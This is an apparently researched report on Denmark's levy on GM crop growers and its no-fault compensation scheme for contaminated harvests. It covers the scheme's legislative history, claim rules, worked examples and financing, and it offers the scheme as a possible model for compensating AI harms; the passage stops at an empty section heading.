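# Denmark's levy on growers of genetically modified crops as a model for compensating AI harms

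## Why Denmark set up compensation for GM contamination

The Danish parliament passed an Act on 4 June 2004 that requires anyone who grows genetically modified (GM) crops commercially to pay the state 100 kroner per hectare a year. The money helps compensate farmers whose conventional or organic harvests lose value because GM material has got into them. Those farmers do not have to sue a neighbour or prove that anyone was careless.

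Someone designing compensation for AI harms might study the Danish scheme because its legislators faced a similar problem. They were preparing for a new technology, and an injured party might never be able to trace a loss to one user of it. Liability law required proof of fault, and insurers would not cover the risk. Harm from AI systems can involve much the same combination of difficulties, although the Danish case is simpler in one respect, since a laboratory can detect the contamination and a market price can measure the loss. The scheme also has no track record, so only its design and the reasons people gave for it can be studied. Danish officials told the Parliament of Western Australia's *Inquiry into Mechanisms for Compensation for Economic Loss to Farmers* (2018) that nobody had yet grown GM crops commercially in Denmark.

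### How contamination happens and why it costs money

A genetically modified (GM) crop has genetic material altered in a way that does not occur through natural reproduction. Coexistence means growing GM, conventional and organic crops in the same region so that farmers can still sell each as GM, conventional or organic. Contamination, which legal texts call admixture, is the unintended presence of GM material in a conventional or organic crop.

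Plants spread their genes through pollen and seed, and the distance varies greatly between species. In the notes to its bill, *Forslag til Lov om dyrkning m.v. af genetisk modificerede afgrøder* (Folketinget, the Danish parliament, 2004), the food ministry contrasted oilseed rape with barley. Rape pollen can travel long distances, and rape seed can survive in the soil for years. Barley spreads hardly any pollen, and its seed does not last long. For nearly all traits, a GM variety spreads in the same way as its conventional counterpart.

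Farmers and hauliers also spread some GM material themselves. *Sameksistens mellem genetisk modificerede, konventionelle og økologiske afgrøder* (Tolstrup, Andersen and colleagues, 2003), the report of an expert group appointed by the food minister, lists straw, sowing and harvesting machines, transport equipment and storage among the main routes of contamination. Seed that drops at harvest can also sprout in later seasons, and the resulting plants, called volunteers, can pollinate the new crop or be harvested with it. The agricultural agency's guidance for growers, *Vejledning om dyrkning af GM-afgrøder* (Landbrugsstyrelsen, 2016), describes this risk. Seed can also be contaminated before the farmer buys it. In 2000 several EU countries, including Denmark, found GM rape seed mixed into conventional varieties, so a farmer's crop could be contaminated even if nobody nearby grew GM crops.

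The Act covers only crops that the EU has already assessed as posing no risk to the environment or to human and animal health, but contamination can still lose a farmer money because of how the harvest must be labelled. In 2003 the EU set a threshold of 0.9% for food and feed, above which even accidental GM material must be labelled. A maize harvest with 0.8% accidental GM material therefore sells as ordinary maize, while one with 1% sells as GM maize. The farmer loses money only if buyers pay less for GM maize, either at the sale or later, when a buyer discovers the contamination and claims back part of the price.

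Organic farmers have more at stake, because organic rules forbid the use of GM crops. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om dyrkning m.v. af genetisk modificerede afgrøder* (2004), the committee report on the bill, the food minister explained that the authorities can order a contaminated organic field back into conversion, and that the farmer must then cultivate it organically for two years before selling its produce as organic again. Tolstrup and colleagues put the cost of a laboratory screening for contamination at about 1,400 kroner, with another 1,100 to measure how much GM material a maize sample held.

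### What the injured farmer faced

Suppose a farmer grows conventional maize 180 metres from a neighbour's GM maize. The neighbour has kept the 150 metres that the Danish rules require, but a storm during flowering carries pollen across, and the farmer's harvest tests at 1.4%. (Apart from the 150 metres, these are illustrative figures.)

Under ordinary Danish liability law, the farmer would have to bring a civil suit and carry the burden of proof. The farmer would have to show fault (*culpa*), meaning that the defendant departed from generally accepted practice, so a suit against a neighbour who kept the required distance would probably fail. A suit against a careless neighbour would be easier to win, but the farmer would still have to prove that the carelessness caused the loss. A laboratory can identify the exact type of GM plant from the point where the inserted gene meets the plant's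 own DNA, but it can't determine which of three nearby farms growing that type the pollen came from. The ministry acknowledged this difficulty in its notes to the bill in Folketinget, and said it was proposing compensation because lawsuits are expensive and slow.

Strict liability would remove one of these obstacles. Under this rule, whoever causes harm must pay for it even if they took reasonable care, so the neighbour would owe the money despite keeping the 150-metre distance. The farmer would still have to go to court and prove whose pollen it was.

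No-fault compensation also means the farmer does not have to sue. It is payment to an injured party without proof that anyone acted wrongly. In Denmark, the state pays the farmer once the harvest meets certain conditions, regardless of the neighbour's conduct. The state then has a right of recourse, which allows it to take over the farmer's legal claim and recover the money from whoever is liable. Because that claim falls under the ordinary fault rule, the state would have a fair case against a neighbour who had planted at 100 metres, but a poor one against the neighbour in the example.

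*Reglerne for kompensation som følge af tab* (2017), a note by Denmark's agricultural agency, then called Landbrugs- og Fiskeristyrelsen, lists four advantages of the compensation scheme for farmers who suffer a loss. They don't have to sue or identify a particular grower, the rules for calculating the loss are fairly simple, and the money should arrive within a reasonable time without lawyers' fees. These advantages make it easier for farmers to get paid but don't increase what they are owed.

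Insurance might have covered the same losses, but in 2004 no Danish insurer offered it. Karen Viggers of the Danish food ministry told the Parliament of Western Australia that this was because insurers did not know the risks. Her explanation is plausible, because commercial GM growing had not begun in Denmark and insurers had no past claims to base a premium on. The ministry also admitted in 2004 that it could not foresee which GM crops would come on sale or how many farmers would want them. The parties behind the Act agreed that insurance should eventually replace the scheme.

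### The choice among models

Legislators had several ways of dealing with such losses. They differ most in a case like the storm, where nobody has broken a rule.

| Model | What the injured farmer must prove | Who bears the loss if every grower kept the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability in court | A grower's fault, causation and the loss | The injured farmer |
| Strict liability | Causation and the loss | The grower whose crop caused it, if the farmer can identify that grower |
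| Payment from taxes | That the harvest meets the conditions for payment | Taxpayers |
| Payment from a levy on GM growers | That the harvest meets the conditions for payment | GM growers as a group |

Vintersborg and Pedersen (2007) reported in *Coexistence of genetically modified, conventional and organic crops in the Nordic countries* that some governments preferred a compensation fund, others left disputes over contamination to the courts, and Denmark's Nordic neighbours had not yet decided. In Denmark, Greenpeace advocated strict liability.

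The ministry's main argument for charging growers, given in the notes to the bill, was that GM farming would be a new form of production in Denmark, so the sectors that stood to profit from its introduction should help pay for the compensation. Steen Bonde, a head of department at the agricultural agency, gave two more reasons in his evidence to the Parliament of Western Australia. He said that whoever brings in a GM crop should be responsible for coexistence, and that conventional and organic farmers should have an easy way to claim.

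Bonde also said that the levy benefits growers, because a small payment partly protects them against a long civil case and a bigger bill. This is the weakest of the reasons. The political agreement behind the Act states that the levy does not release growers from liability, and Landbrugsstyrelsen warns them of this too. Growers who break the rules can still end up in court, facing the state instead of the neighbour, and those who follow the rules would have had little to fear from a fault rule anyway. The levy makes more sense as a contribution to the cost of a new activity than as insurance for growers.

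Under the bill, growers would at first have shared the cost with the rest of the farming sector. The ministry expected so little GM farming in the early years that it planned to draw on existing agricultural funds, the *promilleafgiftsfonde*, as well as the growers' levy.

### The rules around the scheme

Compensation was meant to cover contamination that occurred despite a much larger set of preventive rules. The adopted text, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om dyrkning m.v. af genetisk modificerede afgrøder* (2004), which shares the bill's title, is a framework law. It lets the minister regulate training, sales, notification, distances, storage and cleaning, and leaves nearly all the detail to ministerial orders.

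According to Landbrugsstyrelsen, a farmer who wants to plant GM maize first takes a course of about two days and receives a green authorisation card. Employees who handle the crop take a one-day course and receive a yellow card. Seed suppliers may sell only to someone with a green card. The grower must then tell neighbours which GM crop will be planted and where, by 1 February for spring crops and 1 July for winter crops, so that they can plan around it. For maize, this duty covers every commercially farmed field within 225 metres.

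GM maize must be grown at least 150 metres from a neighbour's conventional or organic maize. The expert group based its distances on Denmark's existing rules for certified seed, which already required farmers to keep varieties pure, and adjusted them in response to newer studies. A neighbour who does not mind some cross-pollination can agree in writing to a shorter distance, but then gives up the right to compensation. The grower must report each GM field to the agency by 21 April, and the agency publishes the field's location online. The grower must then clean machines and stores, remove volunteers (self-sown GM plants) and, for some species, wait a number of years before growing the same crop conventionally or organically on that land. A court can withdraw the authorisation of anyone who spreads GM material through gross or repeated breaches of the rules.

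These rules also make it much easier to establish both a farmer's claim for compensation and the state's claim for recourse. The field reports in the register show whether a GM crop of the right species stood close enough to the contaminated harvest, and a broken distance rule gives the state the evidence of fault it needs.

### From the expert report to the Act

EU policy determined when Denmark acted. The EU had approved no new GM plants since 1998, but new rules on approval and traceability took effect on 15 April 2004. Teknologirådet, the Danish Board of Technology, pointed out that year that these rules opened the way to the first commercial GM growing in Denmark. The EU would judge whether a crop was safe, leaving each member state to decide how farmers should grow it next to other crops.

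The food ministry had begun preparing in 2002 with separate groups of scientists, officials and stakeholders. In January 2003 the government's legal adviser delivered a note on how ordinary liability law would treat pollen spread, and the expert group, Tolstrup and colleagues, finished its report on 25 August. They concluded that coexistence was generally possible as long as GM crops spread only moderately and growers followed the proposed measures. But they could not name measures that would keep contamination under the limits for hybrid rape seed, organic white clover seed and clover pasture, or for organic grass seed if GM grasses became common. Most of these crops covered little land (hybrid rape seed took up about 30 hectares), but clover pasture covered some 223,000 hectares, or 8% of Danish farmland. The group estimated that staying under the limits would add no more than 2% to growing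 costs for maize, potatoes and cereals, but 8 to 21% for organic rape, beet, grasses and clover. The Act compensates for contamination that has happened but does not pay for these precautions.

Mariann Fischer Boel, the food minister, introduced the bill on 19 February 2004. The committee handling it met nine times, sent her 57 written questions and held a public hearing on 11 May. On 25 May the two governing parties, Venstre and the Conservatives, reached an agreement with the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party and the Social Liberals. The agreement, printed in full in the committee report, raised the levy from the 60 kroner in the bill to 100 and dropped the contribution from the agricultural funds for the time being. It also allowed organic farmers to claim for reconversion and for GM seed in what they had sown, and removed the minimum loss of 5,000 kroner that the ministry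 had planned to require.

The experts could not say how to contain GM rape, grasses or clover, so the parties agreed that growers would get no authorisation for these crops until the ministry had issued measures for them. The parties did not rely on compensation as a substitute for those measures. They also recognised that GM farming might affect other farmers in ways nobody could yet identify. The scheme covers the types of loss that people could foresee in 2004, and the parties promised to review its design two years after the Act took effect.

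The Danish People's Party, the Red-Green Alliance and the Christian Democrats opposed the bill. They argued that serious spread was only a matter of time, that the protective distances were unrealistically small and that the compensation rules were wretched. They wanted a moratorium on GM crops and the right for Denmark's regions to declare themselves GM-free. Their prediction about spread has never been tested, because there has been no commercial growing. They also complained that the bill was rushed, which looks fair. The committee reported one day after the political agreement, and parliament adopted the Act nine days after that, leaving much of its content to later ministerial orders. The five parties to the agreement held 144 of the 179 seats, so there was little doubt that the bill would pass. According to Vintersborg and Pedersen, the rules were the first on coexistence in any Nordic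 or EU country when they took effect in 2005.

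## How a farmer's claim would be decided and who would finally pay

Under sections 9 to 11 of the Danish Act, a farmer can get compensation largely by providing a map, a laboratory report and a sales invoice. The consolidated Act of 2017, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om dyrkning m.v. af genetisk modificerede afgrøder*, outlines the conditions. A ministerial order that took effect in July 2022, Landbrugsstyrelsen's *Bekendtgørelse om kompensation for tab på grund af visse forekomster*, sets out the details.

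### Who can claim, and on what proof

Only the farmer who grew the contaminated crop can claim. The notes to the Danish bill rule out later buyers, so a feed company that unknowingly mixes a contaminated harvest into its stock has to rely on ordinary law. Beekeepers worried about GM pollen in their honey, and their association complained that they had no protection. The complaint appears in the Danish Ministry of the Environment's *Questionnaire about the socio-economic implications of the placing on the market*, a collection of official answers and stakeholder comments that reached parliament in 2010.

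Section 9 sets two main conditions. Someone must have grown a GM crop of the same species, or of a related species that can cross with it, within a set distance and in the same season. A laboratory must also be able to identify that GM crop in the claimant's harvest. Landbrugsstyrelsen's guidance for injured farmers, *Vejledning for jordbrugere der har lidt økonomisk tab på grund af forekomst* (2016), explains that the season must match because the GM crop must have had a chance to pollinate the claimant's crop. If a neighbour grew GM maize last year and wheat this year, a farmer whose crop was contaminated by leftover maize plants would seem to have no claim.

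The compensation distance, the farthest the GM field can be from the claimant's crop, depends on what is grown. It is 225 metres for maize, 30 metres for seed potatoes, and 15 metres for beet and potatoes grown for ordinary harvest. A grower of beet seed qualifies within 3,000 metres of GM beet grown for seed, but only within 15 metres of GM beet grown for its roots, which farmers normally harvest before it flowers.

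To set the range for claims, the ministry took the distance that GM growers must keep from their neighbours and added 50% to allow for extreme weather and unusual terrain. The agency measures in a straight line between the nearest edges of the two fields. If only a corner of the claimant's field is within range, the loss on the whole field counts.

The order lists no distances for any other crop, and it allows payment only when a GM crop stood within a listed distance, so a grower of conventional rape, clover or barley can't currently qualify. The ministry planned to set rules for each crop as the EU approved GM varieties, so the omission doesn't mean it thought these crops were safe from contamination. The parties behind the Act had barred GM rape, grasses and clover until such rules existed. When the Parliament of Western Australia asked for the rape distance in 2018, Steen Bonde of the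 agricultural agency had none available. If someone planted GM rape illegally and contaminated a neighbour's conventional rape, the neighbour would still have to sue, despite the plain breach of the rules.

Farmers of food and feed crops, conventional or organic, can claim only if their harvest contains more than 0.9% GM material. For farmers who grow seed for sale, the order uses the EU's labelling threshold for seed, but the EU has never set one, so under the agency's guidance any documented amount is enough.

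Organic farmers can also claim without any GM field nearby if the seed they sowed in good faith already contained GM seed, though conventional farmers who sowed the same seed can't.

It is less clear how much contamination an organic farmer needs to show in that situation. According to the committee report in Folketinget, the threshold and the notice rules still apply. But the agency's guidance treats the 0.9% threshold as one of the conditions that need not be met, and Danish officials told the Western Australians that the threshold for organic seed was zero. The Act waives only the distance and identification conditions, which supports the committee's reading, so an organic farmer with 0.5% contamination in the harvest could not count on being paid.

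### Deadlines and tests

The farmer has to notify the agency within 14 days of when he or she learned, or should have learned, of the contamination. The agency will normally reject a later notice. The right to compensation ends on 1 August of the year after the harvest, even if the farmer discovers the contamination after that date. A farmer who stores maize for eleven months before selling it could therefore lose the claim before the buyer tests the grain.

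The farmer's first notice covers only the crop, the variety, the size and location of the lot, and how the contamination was discovered. Within four weeks the farmer must add where the seed came from, the dates of sowing and harvest, a sketch of the field, the names of any contractors, and how the crop has been stored. According to the notes to the bill in Folketinget, the farmer must report quickly because the state needs the information early if it is to sue whoever caused the loss.

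The farmer must request an official test when sending the notice. The agency or an authorised sampler takes a sample that represents the whole field or lot, so a farmer can't base a claim on the most contaminated row. Bonde said sampling could happen within three days and the analysis within a week. The laboratory first checks for foreign DNA with a PCR test, which copies stretches of DNA so that they can be detected. If it finds any, a second test measures the amount. The laboratory also checks whether the GM type matches one grown within the compensation distance.

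The farmer pays for all this and gets the money back only if the claim succeeds. The agency must state the cost in advance, so a farmer with a borderline result can at least decide whether the test is worth the risk.

If the agency rejects the claim, the farmer can't appeal to another authority, but has four weeks to demand that the agency take the case to court. The ministry wanted farmers to have access to two levels of court whatever their means.

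### Which losses count

The Act limits payment to the drop in the crop's sale price, the cost of sampling and testing, and the losses that organic farmers suffer when they must reconvert land or animals.

The agency calculates the price drop by comparing the price in the farmer's delivery contract with the price the contaminated crop sold for. If there was no contract, it compares market prices for the crop with and without GM material. These prices come from monthly University of Copenhagen statistics, according to the agency's note to parliament, *Reglerne for kompensation som følge af tab på grund af forekomst* (Landbrugs- og Fiskeristyrelsen, 2017). The scheme also covers any part of the price that a buyer claims back after the sale.

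An organic farmer can also recover income lost while land is converted to organic status again, losses on animals that ate the contaminated crop, and subsidies that the authorities withdraw or reclaim. How long conversion takes depends on the crop and on how much GM material got in.

The scheme covers no other losses, such as lost customers, damages that the farmer owes a buyer beyond the price difference, or losses further down the food chain. It also doesn't help a farmer who has promised a buyer less than 0.1% GM material and delivers 0.5%, because the crop is still below the legal threshold. When the Western Australian committee asked why the scheme left out losses such as lost markets, Bonde said this was a political decision.

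These exclusions could leave out most of the damage. In comments collected by the Danish Ministry of the Environment, Greenpeace cited a case in which GM linseed had got into bread and muesli. Companies had to recall the products, which were worth far more than the linseed in them. A scheme that covered only the farmer's price difference would leave nearly all of that loss with the food companies.

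### How nearness replaces proof of the source

A maize farmer claiming under section 9 has to prove that GM maize of a particular type grew near enough and that the laboratory found the same type in the harvest, but not which neighbour caused the contamination. If the other conditions are met, the agency can pay even when it can't identify the source or attributes the spread to the weather.

This makes claims much easier to decide, but some decisions will be wrong. Suppose a contractor's dirty harvester brought in the GM material, and a field of the same GM maize lies 200 metres away. The farmer meets both conditions, although pollen from that field did not cause the loss. The agency's questions about seed, contractors and storage should help it notice such cases. The scheme also turns away farmers whose contamination did come from a GM field, if that field was 230 metres away.

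This seems a reasonable trade for a legislature that wanted quick decisions. It works because pollen gets scarcer with distance and a laboratory can identify the GM type.

### A worked claim

Suppose a farmer grows 80 tonnes of conventional maize under a contract at 1,500 kroner a tonne. The nearest edge of a GM maize field is 180 metres away. The official test finds 1.5% GM material, so the maize needs a GM label and sells for 1,350 kroner a tonne. Testing costs 2,500 kroner. (All the prices are invented.)

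The field is within 225 metres of the GM crop, and the harvest's GM content is above 0.9%. If the laboratory matches the GM type and the farmer meets the deadlines, the agency pays the price difference of 150 kroner per tonne on 80 tonnes, which is 12,000 kroner, plus the 2,500 kroner for testing.

With 0.7% GM material, the maize needs no label and sells at the full price. The claim fails, and the farmer has spent 2,500 kroner on tests. Even if the contract set a limit of 0.5% and the buyer paid less for that reason, the scheme wouldn't cover the difference.

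If the crop contains 1.5% GM material but the GM field is 300 metres away, the farmer suffers the same loss as in the first case but gets no compensation. A lawsuit would probably fail too, because the GM grower kept twice the required distance of 150 metres. The farmer would need to find some other fault, such as an uncleaned machine.

| | 180 m, 1.5% | 180 m, 0.7% | 300 m, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
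| Drop in sale price | 12,000 kr. | 0 | 12,000 kr. |
| Testing | 2,500 kr. | 2,500 kr. | 2,500 kr. |
| Compensation | 14,500 kr. | 0 | 0 |
| Loss left with the farmer | 0 | 2,500 kr. | 14,500 kr. |

If the buyer in the first case also refuses to renew the contract, costing the farmer another 20,000 kroner in profit, the compensation stays at 14,500 kroner. The farmer can sue the GM grower for the 20,000, but must prove that the grower was at fault and caused the loss, that the loss was foreseeable, and how large it was.

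Under Section 11, farmers who accept compensation keep that right for any loss above the payment, and Bonde confirmed that they don't have to sign it away. They can't collect twice for the same loss, so if the GM grower or an insurer covers it, the agency can refuse to pay or demand its money back.

### Whether the state can recover the money

Two sources seem to contradict each other on whether the state can recover compensation from the GM grower. According to a European Commission press release reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises Danish state aid to compensate for losses* (2005), the Danish authorities will "in all cases" act to recover the money from the farmer whose fields the GM material came from. Yet the 2010 questionnaire states that GM growers who have followed the rules "can not be held responsible" for the loss.

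The second statement appears in a parliamentary document but came from the Danish Agriculture and Food Council, a farming industry body. It therefore has less authority than a statement by parliament or the government.

The two statements are also compatible because the state can try to recover money without having a good claim to it. Section 11 gives the minister only whatever claim the injured farmer had, with the same burden of proof, so the state has no claim if the farmer had none.

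The note by Landbrugs- og Fiskeristyrelsen reconciles the two positions. The agency will seek repayment, in court if necessary, whenever it can identify the farmer whose fields the material came from. But Danish law requires fault, so the courts may reject the claim.

The industry council was therefore roughly right about the outcome but overstated the protection. Section 11 does not give immunity to growers who follow the rules. Doing so would be strong evidence against fault, but the grower might still have to defend the case.

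It is uncertain whether officials would sue a grower who had clearly done nothing wrong. In the notes to the bill, the ministry originally planned to try to recover compensation from a grower only where it judged that the legal conditions for liability were met. Three months later, the parties behind the Act agreed that the authority would "always" try to recover the money, and the Commission and the agency later described the policy in similar terms. Officials would probably find a reason to drop hopeless lawsuits, which would waste public money, but the stated policy makes no exception for them.

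Bonde thought the state could probably recover its administrative costs as well as the compensation it paid. According to the notes to the bill, however, the minister takes over the farmer's claim only up to the compensation paid, which is 14,500 kroner in the worked example. The notes are the better guide because they match the wording of section 11.

### In what sense the scheme is no-fault

The scheme is no-fault for the injured farmer, who gets the same payment whether the GM grower was careful, careless or impossible to identify. The grower's own liability is fault-based rather than strict, because the grower has to repay the state only if the state can prove fault under ordinary law. Greenpeace complained that the Danish rules don't make the polluter pay, which is largely true for careful growers, since they pay only the levy.

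The agency can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured farmer helped cause the contamination, deliberately or through carelessness, for example by borrowing tools from a GM grower. It can do the same if the farmer made it harder for the agency to recover the money, perhaps by promising a neighbour in advance not to sue. Farmers who gave up compensation by agreeing to a shorter planting distance can still claim if the neighbour secretly planted a different GM crop from the one they agreed on. Farmers must also take the necessary steps to limit their losses.

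If the state proves that a grower was at fault, that grower ultimately pays for the compensated loss. Otherwise the scheme pays, using money from the growers' levy and the state budget.

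## The levy, the state's money and the scheme's use since 2005

The growers' levy of 100 kroner per hectare covers the scheme's costs "wholly or partly" under section 12 of the Danish Act, and the state pays any remainder. The minister pays compensation under section 9 (consolidated text, Retsinformation), within a limit that parliament sets in the annual budget. The compensation fund, as Danish officials call it, is in practice a budget account that receives the levy and pays claims.

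When the European Commission approved the scheme in 2005, it said in a press release reproduced by Times Higher Education that GM growers finance the scheme entirely. Yet Steen Bonde of the Danish agricultural agency told the Parliament of Western Australia in 2018 that the levy was "a kind of co-financing". A 2017 note by Landbrugs- og Fiskeristyrelsen partly reconciles the two accounts. The levy alone is supposed to finance the scheme over time, but the state advances the money in a year when claims exceed income.

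### What happens in a bad year

Growers must report their GM fields in advance, so the agency expects it can estimate income and claims and have the levy adjusted beforehand. If claims exceed the budgeted income, the agency pays them anyway and the levy goes up the following year. Any surplus either carries forward or lowers the levy.

Suppose farmers grow 5,000 hectares of GM crops and pay 500,000 kroner, but claims come to 1.5 million. The state advances 1 million. If the next year brings 500,000 kroner in new claims on the same area, the levy has to rise to 300 kroner per hectare to cover them and repay the state. But if half the growers give up GM crops after the bad year, and new claims halve too, the rest have to pay 500 kroner per hectare. The growers who left pay nothing towards the losses of the year in which they took part. (These figures are invented.)

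The agency's plan also has a legal difficulty, because the Act itself sets the levy at 100 kroner and section 12 lets the minister decide only how to collect it. Parliament would have to amend the Act to raise the levy, and might not do so within a year.

It's also unclear what would happen if claims exceeded both the levy income and the budget limit. According to the notes to the 2004 bill in Folketinget, total payments in a year cannot exceed the limit. The agency's promise to pay covers claims above the expected *income*, which is a different and probably lower figure. According to the list of questions in Folketinget, members of the committee handling the bill asked the minister how farmers would get their money if claims exceeded the limit. The Act has no rule for rationing payments, such as paying every claimant a proportion or paying in order of application. Parliament could vote more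 money, and probably would for a modest overrun, but the Act doesn't oblige it to.

Bonde, speaking from memory, thought parliament had earmarked about 2 million kroner for the scheme. That equals one year's levy on 20,000 hectares and would cover about 138 claims of 14,500 kroner, the amount in the worked maize example. Each such claim would take one year's levy on 145 hectares.

### Where the 100 kroner came from

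Bonde told the Western Australians that the Department of Food and Resource Economics at the University of Copenhagen had calculated the rate. He said the economists had concluded that growers could afford 100 kroner per hectare and that it would be enough. He first said that nobody had reviewed the figure since, but his colleague Naja Steen Andersen corrected him. The economists had recalculated it in 2016, and the rate stayed the same.

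In the 2004 documents, the choice of rate looks more political than this. When the food ministry originally proposed 60 kroner, it published estimates of GM area and compensation made by Fødevareøkonomisk Institut, a food economics research institute. The parties behind the Act then raised the rate to 100 kroner, but their agreement included no calculation for the new figure. The economists may well have checked 100 kroner and found it reasonable, but the forecasts printed with the bill don't show that it would cover the costs.

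The table shows those forecasts. The areas are the expected levy income divided by 60 kroner, and the third row applies the final rate to the same areas.

| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied GM area (hectares) | 3,300 | 5,000 | 6,700 | 11,700 |
| Levy income at 60 kroner (million kr.) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Levy income at 100 kroner (million kr.) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
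| Expected compensation (million kr.) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Expected cost of the whole scheme (million kr.) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The whole scheme costs much more than the compensation because it also includes casework, laboratory tests and lawsuits. At 100 kroner per hectare, the levy would have covered roughly a quarter to a third of the total. Growers would have had to pay between 120 and 160 kroner per hectare to cover the compensation alone, and between 300 and 420 kroner to cover the whole scheme.

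These numbers are rough, partly because the ministry rounded its forecasts to the nearest 100,000 kroner. They probably understate the gap, because the ministry made the forecasts before the parties widened the scheme's coverage, which would have increased the payouts. Recovering money from growers at fault would have narrowed the gap, but the ministry didn't expect to do so in every case.

### Too low, or unfair?

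Bonde summarised Danish organisations' reactions for the Western Australians. Organic Denmark, the Danish Consumer Council and the Danish Society for Nature Conservation had misgivings about GM crops but supported the scheme and especially the levy, which some of them wanted to be higher. Greenpeace opposed the scheme as inadequate and thought the levy too low. The farmers' union supported the scheme and the levy, provided the ministry paid to set the scheme up. The food industry objected that the levy was an unfair tax on GM growers.

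The Consumer Council's support may have been weaker than Bonde suggested. Late in 2004 the authorities consulted organisations on the detailed rules. Plantedirektoratet's *høringssvar i forbindelse med udkast til bekendtgørelse om dyrkning* (2004), the plant directorate's summary of the replies, records that the Consumer Council lacked the resources to comment and asked not to be counted as for or against the rules. On the farmers' side, Landbrugsraadet, the agricultural council, called the Act's construction exemplary because it protected farmers who did not want GM crops.

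The ministry's own forecasts supported Greenpeace's claim that the levy was too low to pay for the scheme. In the consultation, Greenpeace also asked for the scheme to go beyond its intended scope and cover all the extra costs of GM-free farming, including those of farmers whose crops stay uncontaminated. A levy of 100 kroner would have fallen far short of those costs, as would any rate that growers were likely to accept.

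The food industry's complaint has some force. A grower who follows every rule would probably owe a neighbour nothing in court, yet still pays the levy. The ministry's argument that those who profit from GM crops should contribute also applies to the companies that sell the seed, which pay nothing. The levy also tracks risk poorly, because the rate is the same for every crop. A grower of GM potatoes pays as much per hectare as a grower of GM maize, although the compensation distance for maize is many times longer. If both crops had arrived, potato growers would probably have subsidised maize growers. The levy is still defensible, since someone has to bear losses that nobody caused through carelessness, and the alternative was to leave them with the neighbours. A flat 100 kroner is also cheap to collect.

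The farmers' union was right to worry about the cost of registering and inspecting GM fields. The ministry expected to spend 2 million kroner on computer systems for this work in 2005, ten times what it expected to collect from the levy that year at the original rate.

### EU approval and the insurance that never came

The payments to farmers counted as state aid under EU law, so Denmark needed the Commission's approval before making them. The levy took effect on 9 April 2005, but the compensation rules took effect only on 17 December, after the Commission had approved them in November. During those eight months, a GM grower would have owed the levy while a neighbour with contaminated crops could not have claimed from the scheme, but the gap did no harm because nobody was growing GM crops.

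The Commission approved the scheme for five years, and private insurance was expected to take over. When the officials gave evidence in 2018, Denmark still had no insurance for these losses, and the scheme remained in place. Landbrugs- og Fiskeristyrelsen cites a further Commission decision on the scheme from 15 June 2016, the year the economists recalculated the levy.

Denmark had no commercial GM crop for thirteen years, so insurers had no claims to learn from and little reason to change their minds. A temporary public scheme can help insurance develop only if people use it.

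### No crops, no levy, no claims

In August 2018 Bonde confirmed that the levy had raised no money, because Danish farmers had never grown GM crops commercially. There had been no contamination from Danish GM fields to compensate for, and no grower for the state to pursue.

The scheme remained in force after that. Landbrugsstyrelsen last revised its guidance for farmers who have suffered a financial loss, *Vejledning for jordbrugere der har lidt økonomisk tab* (2016), in June 2024. Its guidance for growers, from the same month, still gives the levy as 100 kroner per hectare.

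The scheme has very likely still not been used as of late 2026, because Danish farmers have had almost no GM crops they could lawfully plant. In a 2016 reply to parliament about GM growing in the EU (Miljø- og Fødevareministeriet, *Miljø- og fødevareministerens besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 14 til L58*), the minister named only one crop, MON810, a maize that resists certain insects. Two months earlier, the Commission had excluded Denmark and many other member states from the area where farmers may grow it.

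New EU rules on gene-edited plants could reduce the range of crops the levy covers before anyone has paid it. Under the 2024 guidance, plants made with CRISPR, a tool for making targeted changes to DNA, fall under the full GM rules, so their growers would owe the levy. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed to exempt many of these plants from most of those rules, provided their changes are limited and could also have been produced by conventional breeding. The exemption applies only after a two-year transition, so it can't have affected Danish fields by late 2026. Once it applies, growers of exempt plants would probably owe no levy. An organic farmer who lost sales because of such a plant would probably have no claim either, since compensation depends on the crop being GM and, for food and feed, on the GM labelling threshold.

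### Did the levy keep farmers away?

Nobody has paid the levy, which might mean that it deterred growers. The chairman of the Western Australian committee raised this possibility with the Danish officials, and Bonde replied that deterrence was neither the scheme's purpose nor its effect. Karen Viggers, of the same ministry, added that Denmark was not allowed to make rules that prevented GM growing. Their evidence on the purpose is credible, but they were defending their own scheme, and a legal duty not to deter growers doesn't show that the rules deterred nobody.

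Agricultural Biotechnology Europe, an industry body, told Plantedirektoratet in 2004 that the requirements were out of proportion to the risk and would put most farmers off GM crops. Its comments covered the whole package, including separation distances, training and the duty to inform neighbours, not just the levy. It also feared vandalism if the authorities published the location of GM fields.

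The levy was a small part of that package. A farmer with 20 hectares of GM maize would pay 2,000 kroner a year. The ministry estimated that each grower would also pay 2,700 kroner once for the training course and spend 200 to 2,000 kroner a year to clean machines, stores and vehicles. Inspections could cost far more, because growers were eventually supposed to pay for them in full. On the ministry's forecasts for 2008, inspections and related casework would cost about 260 kroner per hectare, more than twice the levy, although the ministry planned to use recycled carbon-tax revenue to reduce the bill at first.

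The timing also counts against the levy as the main cause. The EU had approved 14 GM plants for sale by 1998, but by February 2004 Danish farmers had grown none of them commercially, even though there was no levy then. Some of these plants would not have suited Danish farms, which supports the simpler explanation that farmers had little reason to grow what was available. Morten Storgaard, another of the Danish officials, made the same point about more recent applications, which were for crops that resisted insects found to be a problem in southern Europe but not in Denmark. A Danish farmer would have paid for a trait with no use.

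GM rape, grasses and clover might have interested more Danish farmers, but they never reached the market. According to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om dyrkning m.v* (2015), a bill to amend the Act, none of these crops had EU approval for growing, so the minister had never needed the power to withhold authorisation for them.

That bill gave the minister a broader power to restrict or ban a GM crop, or a group of them, on weighty grounds. It followed an EU directive of March 2015 that let member states keep GM crops out for reasons other than safety. The power, now in section 4, came too late to explain why no GM crops were grown in the first ten years, but it makes later growing less likely. Storgaard said Denmark had already decided in one round of applications to refuse the crops even if the EU approved them.

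Bonde thought consumers' reluctance was perhaps the main reason farmers didn't plant GM crops. He gave no figures, and the effect of weak demand is hard to separate from that of the lack of useful crops. Still, a farmer who expects buyers to refuse a harvest won't plant it, even without the 100-kroner levy. The levy may have discouraged planting slightly, but nothing in the evidence suggests that it changed any farmer's decision.

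### Portugal and Western Australia

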